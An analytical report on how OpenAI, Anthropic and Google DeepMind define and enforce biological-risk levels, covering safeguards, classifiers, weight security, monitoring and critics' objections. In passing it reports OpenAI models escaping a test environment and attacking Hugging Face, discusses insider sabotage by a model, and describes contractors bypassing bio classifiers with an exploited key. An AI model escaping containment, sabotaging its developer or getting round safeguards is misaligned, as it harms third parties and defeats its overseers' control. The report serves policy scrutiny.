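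The sceptical reading is that OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent High without proof and could withdraw the label without proof too. The April framework supports this reading, because it does not mention treating a model as High on suspicion and commits OpenAI only to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 rule was firmer, because it made designation on suspicion the default. Anthropic applied that rule to Claude Opus 4 two months before OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent, which no rule obliged it to do.

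OpenAI also decides on the High designation separately for each launch, so it can lift the designation by leaving it off the next model, without reversing an earlier decision. The framework doesn't specify any evidence that OpenAI must produce first, and the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

OpenAI has so far kept using the High label. Shortly after ChatGPT agent, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High and repeated almost word for word that it had no definitive evidence. In 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research. Because OpenAI applies the label without definitive evidence, outsiders can't tell from it whether the evidence has grown stronger.

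On October 30, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, which it offers only to organisations it has approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model scored above OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High on three of four biological tests. With these scores, OpenAI no longer has to judge a model's risk on suspicion alone.

But those results depend on how OpenAI counts refusals. On a test of biological-risk knowledge with an indicative threshold of 80%, the model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, in case safety training was hiding ability, which raised the score to 85.0%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, has the same weights but refused more often and scored only 63.3% without this adjustment. The adjustment is cautious and sensible, because training a model to refuse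 doesn't remove its knowledge. If OpenAI dropped the adjustment, the model's score on that test would fall back below the threshold.

The definition may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework again, this time because of Astra's cyber abilities. Any new text could move the 2021 baseline or redefine High, and the models OpenAI now treats as High would then have to meet a different test.

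## What OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels require since April 2025

Once OpenAI treats a model as High in biology, whether it has confirmed the capability or only suspects it, it must protect the model before releasing it. The April 2025 revision of its framework changed how much protection is enough. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model with and without safeguards in each risk area. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored "high" or below with safeguards. In biology, Medium meant that the model gave trained experts better help with known threats. OpenAI therefore had to hold back a model with High capabilities until its safeguards reduced the help an attacker could get to the Medium level. OpenAI (2025) restated this rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the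 Paris AI summit, two months before dropping it.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

| Duty | December 2023 | April 2025 |
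|---|---|---|
| Before releasing a High model | Bring the remaining risk down to Medium | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Before developing a Critical model further | Bring the remaining risk down to High | Specify safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard, and have them in place |
| Checking the safeguards | Run the same tests again on the protected model | Gather evidence on each safeguard in a Safeguards Report |
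| Testing during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen point, if forecasts suggest severe risk before release |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and can find testers |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly | Low priority; continuous attack-testing instead |

### From a score to a judgement

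OpenAI dropped the second score because it considered re-testing a protected model a "flawed approach". The criticism has merit, because refusals hide a model's knowledge without removing it. For example, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights, but Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on the test of biological-risk knowledge and Astra refused 29.2%. Astra's share of correct answers was 15 points lower. A rule based on scores would count that difference as safety, although anyone who got past Astra's refusals would find the same knowledge. The 2023 framework did tell testers to look for the worst case on the protected model, which would have caught some of this.

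But when OpenAI removed the faulty way of measuring remaining risk, it also removed the ceiling on that risk. OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because neither had played a part in its operations. However, Medium had served as the ceiling, and no defined level has replaced it.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the change a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments, but concluded in the same commentary that it made little practical difference. Both versions let OpenAI release a model with High abilities once safeguards make the danger acceptable, and he thought that showing this was logically the same as bringing the risk down to Medium. He may be right about the logic, but outsiders lost a point of reference. Before the change, they could have argued that a particular release still helped beginners and so exceeded Medium, whereas now they would have to argue about the meaning of "sufficiently".

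Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work. The company decides case by case how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result counts as a pass. Suppose 20 testers each try once to get dangerous help from a model, and all fail. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14% per attempt. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures. OpenAI could accept either result without breaking its framework.

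OpenAI does name three claims that it can make about a biological release:

- The model's refusals hold up against people trying to get round them.
- Monitoring would stop misuse before it did unacceptable harm.
- The people with access will not misuse the model.

OpenAI has to establish at least one of these claims for every plausible route to severe harm. Stein-Perlman objected that if the case rests on a single claim and OpenAI has misjudged it, the whole case fails. The framework allows OpenAI to rely on a single claim, but it probably would not do so in practice. Its announcement of the new framework described its approach as defence in depth, meaning several overlapping protections. The framework's appendix suggests evidence for each claim, such as the results of public jailbreak contests or the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak, but OpenAI calls these examples illustrative and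 not a checklist.

Mowshowitz doubted that these safeguards would be enough for a model well above the High threshold. He wrote that filters and identity checks make misuse harder, but that nobody knows how to make them robust, so they mostly delay misuse.

### Tighter security, fewer scheduled checks

OpenAI tightened the framework's security requirements more clearly than any other part. In 2023 it listed measures that better security "might require", such as giving fewer people access to the model weights. In 2025 it committed to a long list of practices for High models, including round-the-clock monitoring, strict access limits and regular audits by outside security firms. Mowshowitz thought a company in OpenAI's position should already be doing most of this. That's a fair criticism of how much the list demands, but a company is easier to hold to definite commitments than to possible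 ones.

OpenAI also promised to publish information about the safeguards on any model above High. It explained that its earlier models had been safe largely because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, but that the safety of later models would depend on safeguards, which take more planning than measuring capability.

The duties that OpenAI dropped mostly concerned when it had to test its models and who else would check them. The most serious loss is the schedule for testing during training, because a duty to stop developing a Critical model only works if the developer notices that the model has become Critical. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI was to test its models before, during and after training, including every time effective compute more than doubled. Under the 2025 framework, it tests before release, and earlier only if its own forecasts justify it.

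Under the 2023 text, independent auditors were also to check the test results and safeguards, as often as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided. In 2025 OpenAI promised to work with outside testers when it judged that a release needed them and they were available. The board's oversight also weakened slightly. The 2023 text had the chief executive consult the board before appointing the advisory group, and the board was to receive documents without asking. The new text omits the consultation and lets the board require reports.

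Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz noticed that a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, whereas a High rating in biology requires safeguards only against malicious users. OpenAI said it may widen the requirement once models can carry out long tasks unsupervised. Until it does, OpenAI can meet its obligations for a model with High biological abilities without any evidence about what the model would do on its own initiative.

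### Four conditions for following a careless rival

The competitor clause is new in the April 2025 framework. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area of risk, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its safeguards.
3. It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
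4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger for everyone and limits how much good OpenAI's safeguards can do. A person who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever chatbot gives it.

On paper the clause is stricter than the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier, since Anthropic didn't promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But the fourth condition only requires OpenAI to be more protective than the rival, so if the rival has no safeguards, almost any filter is enough. The third condition also becomes easier to meet, because OpenAI adds less risk by offering dangerous help that is already freely available elsewhere. The clause therefore lets OpenAI relax its safeguards most when the rival's are weakest.

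Mowshowitz accepted the general idea and liked the public acknowledgement because it would expose the other company. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party compare the safeguards, since otherwise two companies could each claim the other was careless. He also worried that OpenAI would use the clause as an excuse when the rival's model was much weaker than its own. Stein-Perlman considered the clause mostly a distraction. He argued that with a standard as loose as "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI could always say it met its requirements, so it would never need permission to lower them.

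A less prominent passage supports him. When the advisory group decides whether the safeguards on any High model are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and how well they are protected. None of the four conditions applies to that judgement. Because the baseline is set at 2021, rivals' chatbots don't affect whether a model reaches OpenAI's threshold, but they can still affect how much protection OpenAI thinks a High model needs, without any public announcement.

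### Whether the framework guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is the harshest assessment of the framework. It uses affordance analysis, a method from the study of designed objects that examines what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for its users. A speed bump, for instance, discourages fast driving, and a locked gate refuses entry. The paper labels each clause of the framework according to whether it allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses something, considering in turn OpenAI's chief executive, its advisory group and its board's safety committee. It also compares the dangers that OpenAI tracks with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk.

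They came to three conclusions:

- OpenAI's framework requests tests for parts of three of the 24 kinds of risk, biological weapons among them, and demands none.
- It encourages the release of models with Medium abilities.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if a competitor has done so.

The first conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a demand. The researchers note that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" and that the chief executive could choose not to carry it out. By that standard, no voluntary policy could guarantee anything, however strict its wording, so the method can't separate a strong framework from a weak one.

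The researchers' conclusion about Medium is their weakest. OpenAI deleted the label, and by the researchers' own vocabulary, not mentioning something would normally count as allowing it. The researchers also combine the old label with the 2025 definition of severe harm, although OpenAI had never defined Medium in terms of mass casualties.

Applying the same method to the 2023 framework gives nearly the same result. That version explicitly permitted the release of Medium models, gave the chief executive the final decision, and included the sentence that troubled the researchers, which lets the leadership act without the advisory group. Only the competitor clause is new in 2025. Coggins and colleagues studied only the 2025 version, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their paper is evidence that the framework is weak but not that the rewrite weakened it.

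Their account of who holds power is more convincing. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides what resources it gets, and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board can reverse a decision but doesn't have to review one. Coggins and colleagues add that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, which may have been out of date when they wrote. Even without that point, every safeguard in the framework depends on a decision that OpenAI's leadership can change, and their title is accurate in that sense. The levels can still have an effect, and in 2026 OpenAI had to apply both of them.

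### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the approved customer

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology at its release in October 2026. OpenAI had added no training data and done no further tuning. The model differs from Astra in how much it will answer and who may use it. OpenAI says the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

OpenAI screens customers in place of some of those refusals. Each organisation must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and control over which of its staff can access it. Companies face further checks, and government bodies have a separate route limited to biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. The model is not available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window. OpenAI's *Introducing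 GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes the same trusted-access programme for the previous version, which OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide that September.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused 1.8% of the same questions, so the new model is stricter than its predecessor but looser than Astra. The framework did not require either refusal rate. OpenAI had to have safeguards that it considered sufficient, but it could decide how much to rely on refusals and how much on vetting.

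The 2023 framework allowed something similar, because OpenAI mentioned restricting a release to trusted parties as a possible way to bring the risk back down to Medium. But the old method of checking, which was to test the model again, would have worked poorly here. Vetting customers doesn't change the model's answers, so the score would have stayed the same.

Vetting probably works well against novices, the group the High level covers, since few of them work unsupervised at an approved laboratory. It is much less effective against trained people, who would be the main users and no longer count towards High. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 thought people with laboratory experience stood to gain the most. To prevent misuse by this group, OpenAI relies on the customer's own controls and on review of the model's output.

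### Astra reaches Critical

No OpenAI model is known to have reached Critical in biology, so the only guide to what that level requires comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyber abilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls.

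The halt was partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by mid-August some Astra training and testing met the new standards, while a significant number of tasks remained paused. OpenAI also suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Automated systems inspected the model's activity continuously and were meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%. These measures are expensive, but the attack on Hugging Face would have justified many of them anyway, so they can't all be attributed to the Critical level.

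On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. No earlier model had been more than suspected of meeting it. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it that week. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

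The Critical designation therefore led to a pause of a few weeks and a restricted release. This is consistent with the framework, which stops development only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI described its safeguards for High in some detail but none for Critical, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it declared Astra Critical. It cited the April 2025 framework and used the announcement itself to describe the safeguards that Critical abilities require.

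Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that safeguards for Critical needed to exist before a model reached that level. With Astra, OpenAI paused on suspicion, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating, which partly meets his concern. But the company was still working out the standard when it already had the model. The halt for Critical biological abilities has the same wording, so OpenAI could end it the same way, by writing a standard and judging that it had met it. A mistake would matter more there, because nobody can recall a pathogen, whereas software makers can patch a flaw after an attack.

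### A rewrite without a published text

Concerns other than biology prompted the rewrite that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026. Constantin cites Astra's cyber abilities and the Hugging Face attack as causes, and reports that OpenAI no longer thought the document suited the systems it was building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, so there is no new wording on biology to compare with the old. It has published related documents that readers could mistake for the new framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. In late September, OpenAI released guidelines for one stage of training, and *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, quotes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI was still using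 the High and Critical levels when it rated GPT-Rosalind-6 at the end of October.

Who will do the assessments is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that research leaders for each area, including biology, report to its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

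OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, is the most recent indication of where the rules are heading. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. That would be stricter than the 2025 framework, which concentrates on the point of release. OpenAI also mentions holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. However, OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews every release the framework covers, although the leadership can decide without it. The phrase may be loose drafting in a blog post, but if OpenAI carried it into the new framework, the group's review would become optional for biological releases too.

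## Anthropic's first use of its biological safeguards, from May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. It applied them because it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a beginner with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the threshold it by then called CBRN-3. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but the default rule it had adopted in October 2024 did not require it to. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had cut back what ASL-3 required.

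### A change to one footnote

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, against misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, against theft of the weights. Anthropic must be able to stop thieves including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. The revision of May 14 changed the footnote about employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required the company to mitigate "most insider risk" and let it disregard only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to mitigate "basic insider risk" and let it disregard "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

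Anthropic classed an employee as a sophisticated insider based on access rather than skill. The category covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A skilled thief who has no such access and can't request it is therefore a basic insider. The two definitions overlap, because an employee who could request access but hasn't yet done so fits both.

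The revision changed the part about states less than its wording suggests. The main text of version 2.1 had already excluded protection against state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, including those that compromised an insider. Most of the protection the revision removed was against an employee with access who steals the weights for money, or for a criminal gang or terrorist organisation.

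### What ASL-3 required

Both standards went well beyond ASL-2, which had covered all of Anthropic's earlier models.

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Refusal training, automated detection and a usage policy | Several layers of defence that withstand persistent attempts |
| Jailbreaks | Ways to report them, and a bounty for the worst | Anthropic must find and fix them before they meaningfully help an attacker |
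| Looser versions of the model | Rare exceptions for customised models | Only for trusted users, with other controls that give equal assurance |
| Theft of the weights | Stop most opportunistic attackers | Stop most attackers, except targeted state programmes, a few of the strongest other groups, and insiders with access |

The most important new measure against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that would continually rescore an answer as the model wrote it and could intervene partway through. Afterwards, a small model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. If someone found a jailbreak that Anthropic couldn't patch at once, it would change the model's instructions in the meantime. Partners who needed looser safeguards,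 such as safety testers, would have to show that they were trustworthy and their use was beneficial.

Anthropic planned to protect the weights by ending standing high-privilege access, requiring a second person to approve each temporary grant, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. If it did so, few employees would have had standing access by 2025, and the size of the excluded group would depend mainly on how many could request temporary access.

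The designation also required Anthropic to notify the US government that a model needed more than ASL-2, and to check that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-4, the next threshold up. Anthropic had added that threshold only seven weeks before the launch, without yet describing the protections that would go with it.

### Why the timing looked bad

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, criticised the revision the day after the launch. He welcomed the new protections but objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its own standard at the last minute. "Quietly" is a little harsh, since Anthropic logged the change and published a marked-up comparison, and Greenblatt thanked it for doing so.

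Greenblatt's main suspicion, based on the dates, was that the security measures Anthropic had ready met the new wording of its policy but not the old. Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, or a temporary equivalent, as soon as it decided that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the threshold. If it had already met the old wording, it would have had little reason to change it that week. If Greenblatt was right, the company might have been in breach of its policy before May 14.

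Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or found a weakness in a late security review and covered it with temporary restrictions until it revised the standard. It might also have decided about Opus 4 only after the revision, but that would have left eight days before release, and Greenblatt hoped it wasn't true. Anthropic had to report any temporary measures to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but not to the public, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

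The suspicion remains unproven, but Greenblatt's complaint about visibility holds even if Anthropic complied throughout. The size of the change, for example, is unclear because Anthropic did not explain what counted as a system that processes model weights. Greenblatt guessed that people with access to such systems would include anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic wrote of a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, but gave no figure.

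Greenblatt also doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised crime without the old standard, because criminals commonly break in by hijacking an employee's account. Anthropic still had to stop these hackers, since they are outsiders, but the defences against a hacker using an engineer's account are largely the same as those against the engineer. Either Anthropic kept most of these defences and the footnote changed little in practice, or it relaxed them and became more vulnerable to criminals. Greenblatt added that employees who understand security often test it by asking how they would steal the weights themselves, so excluding employees from the standard would also make it harder for staff to tell whether the company was meeting it.

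### Biology and AI research

Greenblatt was much less worried about biology than about AI research, though his opening lines alone don't show this. He was "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that security matters little for CBRN-3. His remaining concern was that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it might then spread widely while people found better ways to draw out its abilities. He did not think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal.

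AI research was different because Anthropic required the same security standard, ASL-3, for models able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Greenblatt thought such a model should require ASL-4 security because it could greatly speed up the work of any rival or hostile group that stole it. The policy might require only ASL-3 until AI made research roughly five times faster. The criticism was about future models, as Anthropic still judged in February 2026 that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold.

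Anthropic defended the change for both biology and AI research. For biology, it reasoned that the danger comes from large numbers of people getting access to unguarded models, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, than through theft. A few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For AI research, it was concerned about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't depend on theft. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" and did not address in its changelog whether it had met the previous wording.

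The argument about biology is reasonable, but it focuses on how many employees could steal a model, and the risk depends more on what a thief would do with it. One thief is enough if he publishes the weights, because nobody can patch a published model as Anthropic can patch a jailbreak. Someone who steals for profit would probably keep the model scarce, which favours Anthropic, but someone who steals for a cause might not.

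### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic was right that unguarded access was the larger danger, but it mistakenly gave contractors such access for almost a year. It disclosed this on August 14, 2026, in its second Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the dangers from its models. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with the biological classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

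The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers had no flagged conversations to look at. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers the lower threshold covers. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, for instance for red-teaming (trying to draw harmful answers out of a model so the developer can fix them).

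After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the users had typed and flag harmful biological content:

| Flagged as high risk | Transcripts | Who read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No staff reading reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | Staff read 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | Staff read all |
| Total | 1,197 | |

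Staff found no clearly concerning misuse and a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring, but the review was weakest on the transcripts where an attacker was most likely to appear. Someone who took a red-teaming job to get dangerous help would have produced transcripts that looked like everyone else's red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Even if all 30 were harmless, at 95% confidence up to about 34 of the 378 could have been real attempts. The count of 1,197 also depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. The short conversations are less reassuring because the average contractor had thousands of exchanges and could have spread a long project over many conversations.

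Anthropic also corrected its first Risk Report, from February 2026, which had rated the risk "very low" and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk in February was "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the full document, confirms that the correction applies to known chemical and biological weapons, not novel ones. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about.

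### What the policy required of the contractor platforms

Version 2.2 was in force until February 24, 2026, which covers most of the gap. Its best-known test, that attackers must be highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help, applied only to "generally accessible systems", and a platform open only to hired contractors arguably wasn't one. The contractors were still covered by another rule, which let Anthropic give people a version with fewer safeguards only if it had criteria for trusting them and could show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and record-keeping, gave equivalent assurance. In this case the vetting was poor and the recording was off.

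Anthropic had also promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an attacker could misuse its models, but it left out a platform with 50,000 users. On a plain reading, Anthropic fell short of its own deployment standard from the month it first applied the standard. This seems to have been an accident, unlike the change to the footnote, but it is the more serious failure for biological safety. In May 2025, outsiders could compare the two versions of the footnote, but they had no way of finding the classifier gap, which Anthropic itself took eleven months to find.

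A smaller incident on the same platforms supports the same conclusion. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models and had used the models for purposes outside their work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors took no model weights, so the security standard would not have covered their actions.

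### Protection that might not otherwise have existed

For ordinary users, the designation probably produced extra protection. The best evidence is a comparison with other companies. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and that their safeguards were much worse. This is one critic's estimate, but he had no reason to flatter Anthropic. OpenAI did not adopt comparable precautions until July 2025, for ChatGPT agent.

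Anthropic had been planning classifiers since October 2024 and might have released them even without a duty to do so. But classifiers also block legitimate work, which hurts a company that sells answers. In 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described retraining the classifier on a newer model, after consulting experts inside and outside the company, so that it would block many fewer harmless biology questions. Without a duty tied to release, a company has a good reason to wait until its classifier blocks less legitimate work.

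WDBO (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had found unnamed actors attempting research that could have led to biological weapons, among other misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it blocked the misuse it identified. This is evidence that safeguards are needed, but less clear evidence that the classifiers work, because it covers only the attempts Anthropic caught, and other kinds of monitoring may have caught them.

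The security benefit is harder to judge. Anthropic had to do more than under ASL-2, but it lowered the standard just before applying it and published no measure of how well it was doing. For the contractors, the designation added little or nothing for most of its first year. With the logging off, they may have had less oversight than under ASL-2, which requires automated detection.

The designation also covered fewer models than one might expect from the default rule. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, because existing models already did so well on virology tests. Anthropic's leadership decided that it could, so Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2. The policy also did not fix how much a classifier had to block once a model was under ASL-3, so Anthropic could widen what its classifier let through, as it did with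 Fable 5, without revising the policy.

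## Google DeepMind's revisions of its biological capability level

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their biological safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies instead on an alert meant to go off while a model is still some way short of the dangerous level. Google calls that level a critical capability level, the minimum capability a model would need to contribute to severe harm if nobody added protections. Google has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It rewrote the biological level in the second and third versions, and in the fourth it kept the wording and added a lower level.

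### Who counts, and how much harm

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two biological levels, one for amateurs and one for experts. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, merged them into a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Version 3.0, released that September, changed which people and what harm the level covers.

| Version | Who gets the help | What help | What harm |
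|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, amateur level | A non-expert | Significant help developing known biological threats | Greater ability to cause severe harm |
| 1.0, expert level | Someone with a PhD or above | Significant help developing novel biological threats | An incident of high severity |
| 2.0 | A low-resourced actor | Significant help with dual-use scientific protocols | Substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties |
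| 3.0 and 3.1 | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

The February revision classes people by resources, not training, so it still covers a microbiologist working alone on a small budget. It dropped experts with well-equipped laboratories, whom the 2024 version had covered if the model helped with a novel threat. In September, Google extended the level to medium-resourced actors, which covers some of these experts again, though it has not said where "medium" ends.

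Google also narrowed the kind of help that counts and then widened it. In 2024 it listed suggesting attack strategies as an example of dangerous help. From February 2025 it counted only help with dual-use protocols, which are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that planned well but knew little about laboratory work could have reached the 2024 level and missed the 2025 one. Since September 2025 any uplift counts if it occurs in one of Google's reference scenarios. The framework doesn't describe these scenarios, so an outsider can't tell which kinds of help they cover.

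The new measure of harm is ambiguous too. Google doesn't define "severe", or say whether the expected harm itself has to be severe or whether any added chance of a severe attack is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.3%. The additional expected harm is 0.2% of 100,000, or 200 deaths a year. If "severe" starts at 1,000 deaths, the model reaches the level only under the second reading.

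In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The Frontier Model Forum's biosecurity analysis, published four months earlier, gives reasons to doubt that the wording is sharper. It distinguishes thresholds that describe a scenario from thresholds that set an unacceptable level of risk. Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test, and risk estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. Google's September wording combines a scenario with an estimate of expected harm, so it has both problems.

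Google has made the baseline for its biological capability level clearer. The 2024 comparison was with "other means", which could have included other companies' chatbots. Since February 2025 it has been with people who use no generative AI. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, a rival's chatbot can't raise Google's baseline, but it isn't fixed to a date and can still rise as ordinary search engines and databases improve.

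### The level below, added in April 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "tracked capability levels" for less extreme dangers. A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN if its uplift creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google must then assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and an internal body must accept that risk before Google releases the model externally. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed its Medium level a year earlier.

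The most detailed outside review is *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), published on Frontier Risk, a blog by staff of GovAI, a research organisation that had commented on Google's second version. The review calls the new level good practice that other companies should consider, but objects that Google hasn't explained the difference between significant and severe harm. This matters because a model at the critical level needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that Google has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and has a recommended standard of security. Neither applies to a model at the tracked level, so Google can lighten its own duties by judging that a possible attack would be significant rather than severe.

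### What an alert leads to

An alert means that a model may reach the critical level before Google next tests it properly, so where Google sets the alert depends on how often it tests. In 2024 Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to set the alert at least that far below the critical level. Anthropic's first policy had the same sixfold gap but a test at every fourfold increase, which left some margin. Google's minimum gap left none, because a model just short of the alert at one test could be just short of the critical level at the next.

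Google dropped these figures in February 2025 and promised only to test "regularly". By September it was reassessing a released model when a new version had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Since April 2026 it has reassessed only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids needless testing of minor updates, but it also lets Google skip a full test because it expects to be satisfied with the result.

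Once an alert goes off, Google has to work out how near the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk, and write a response plan, bringing in outside experts "as needed". Most plans will centre on safeguards, according to all three versions since February 2025. Before version 3.1, the plan for a model still far from the level could consist of more testing. Version 3.1 instead lets Google change the alert threshold if it judges that the model is far from the level and its risks are acceptable.

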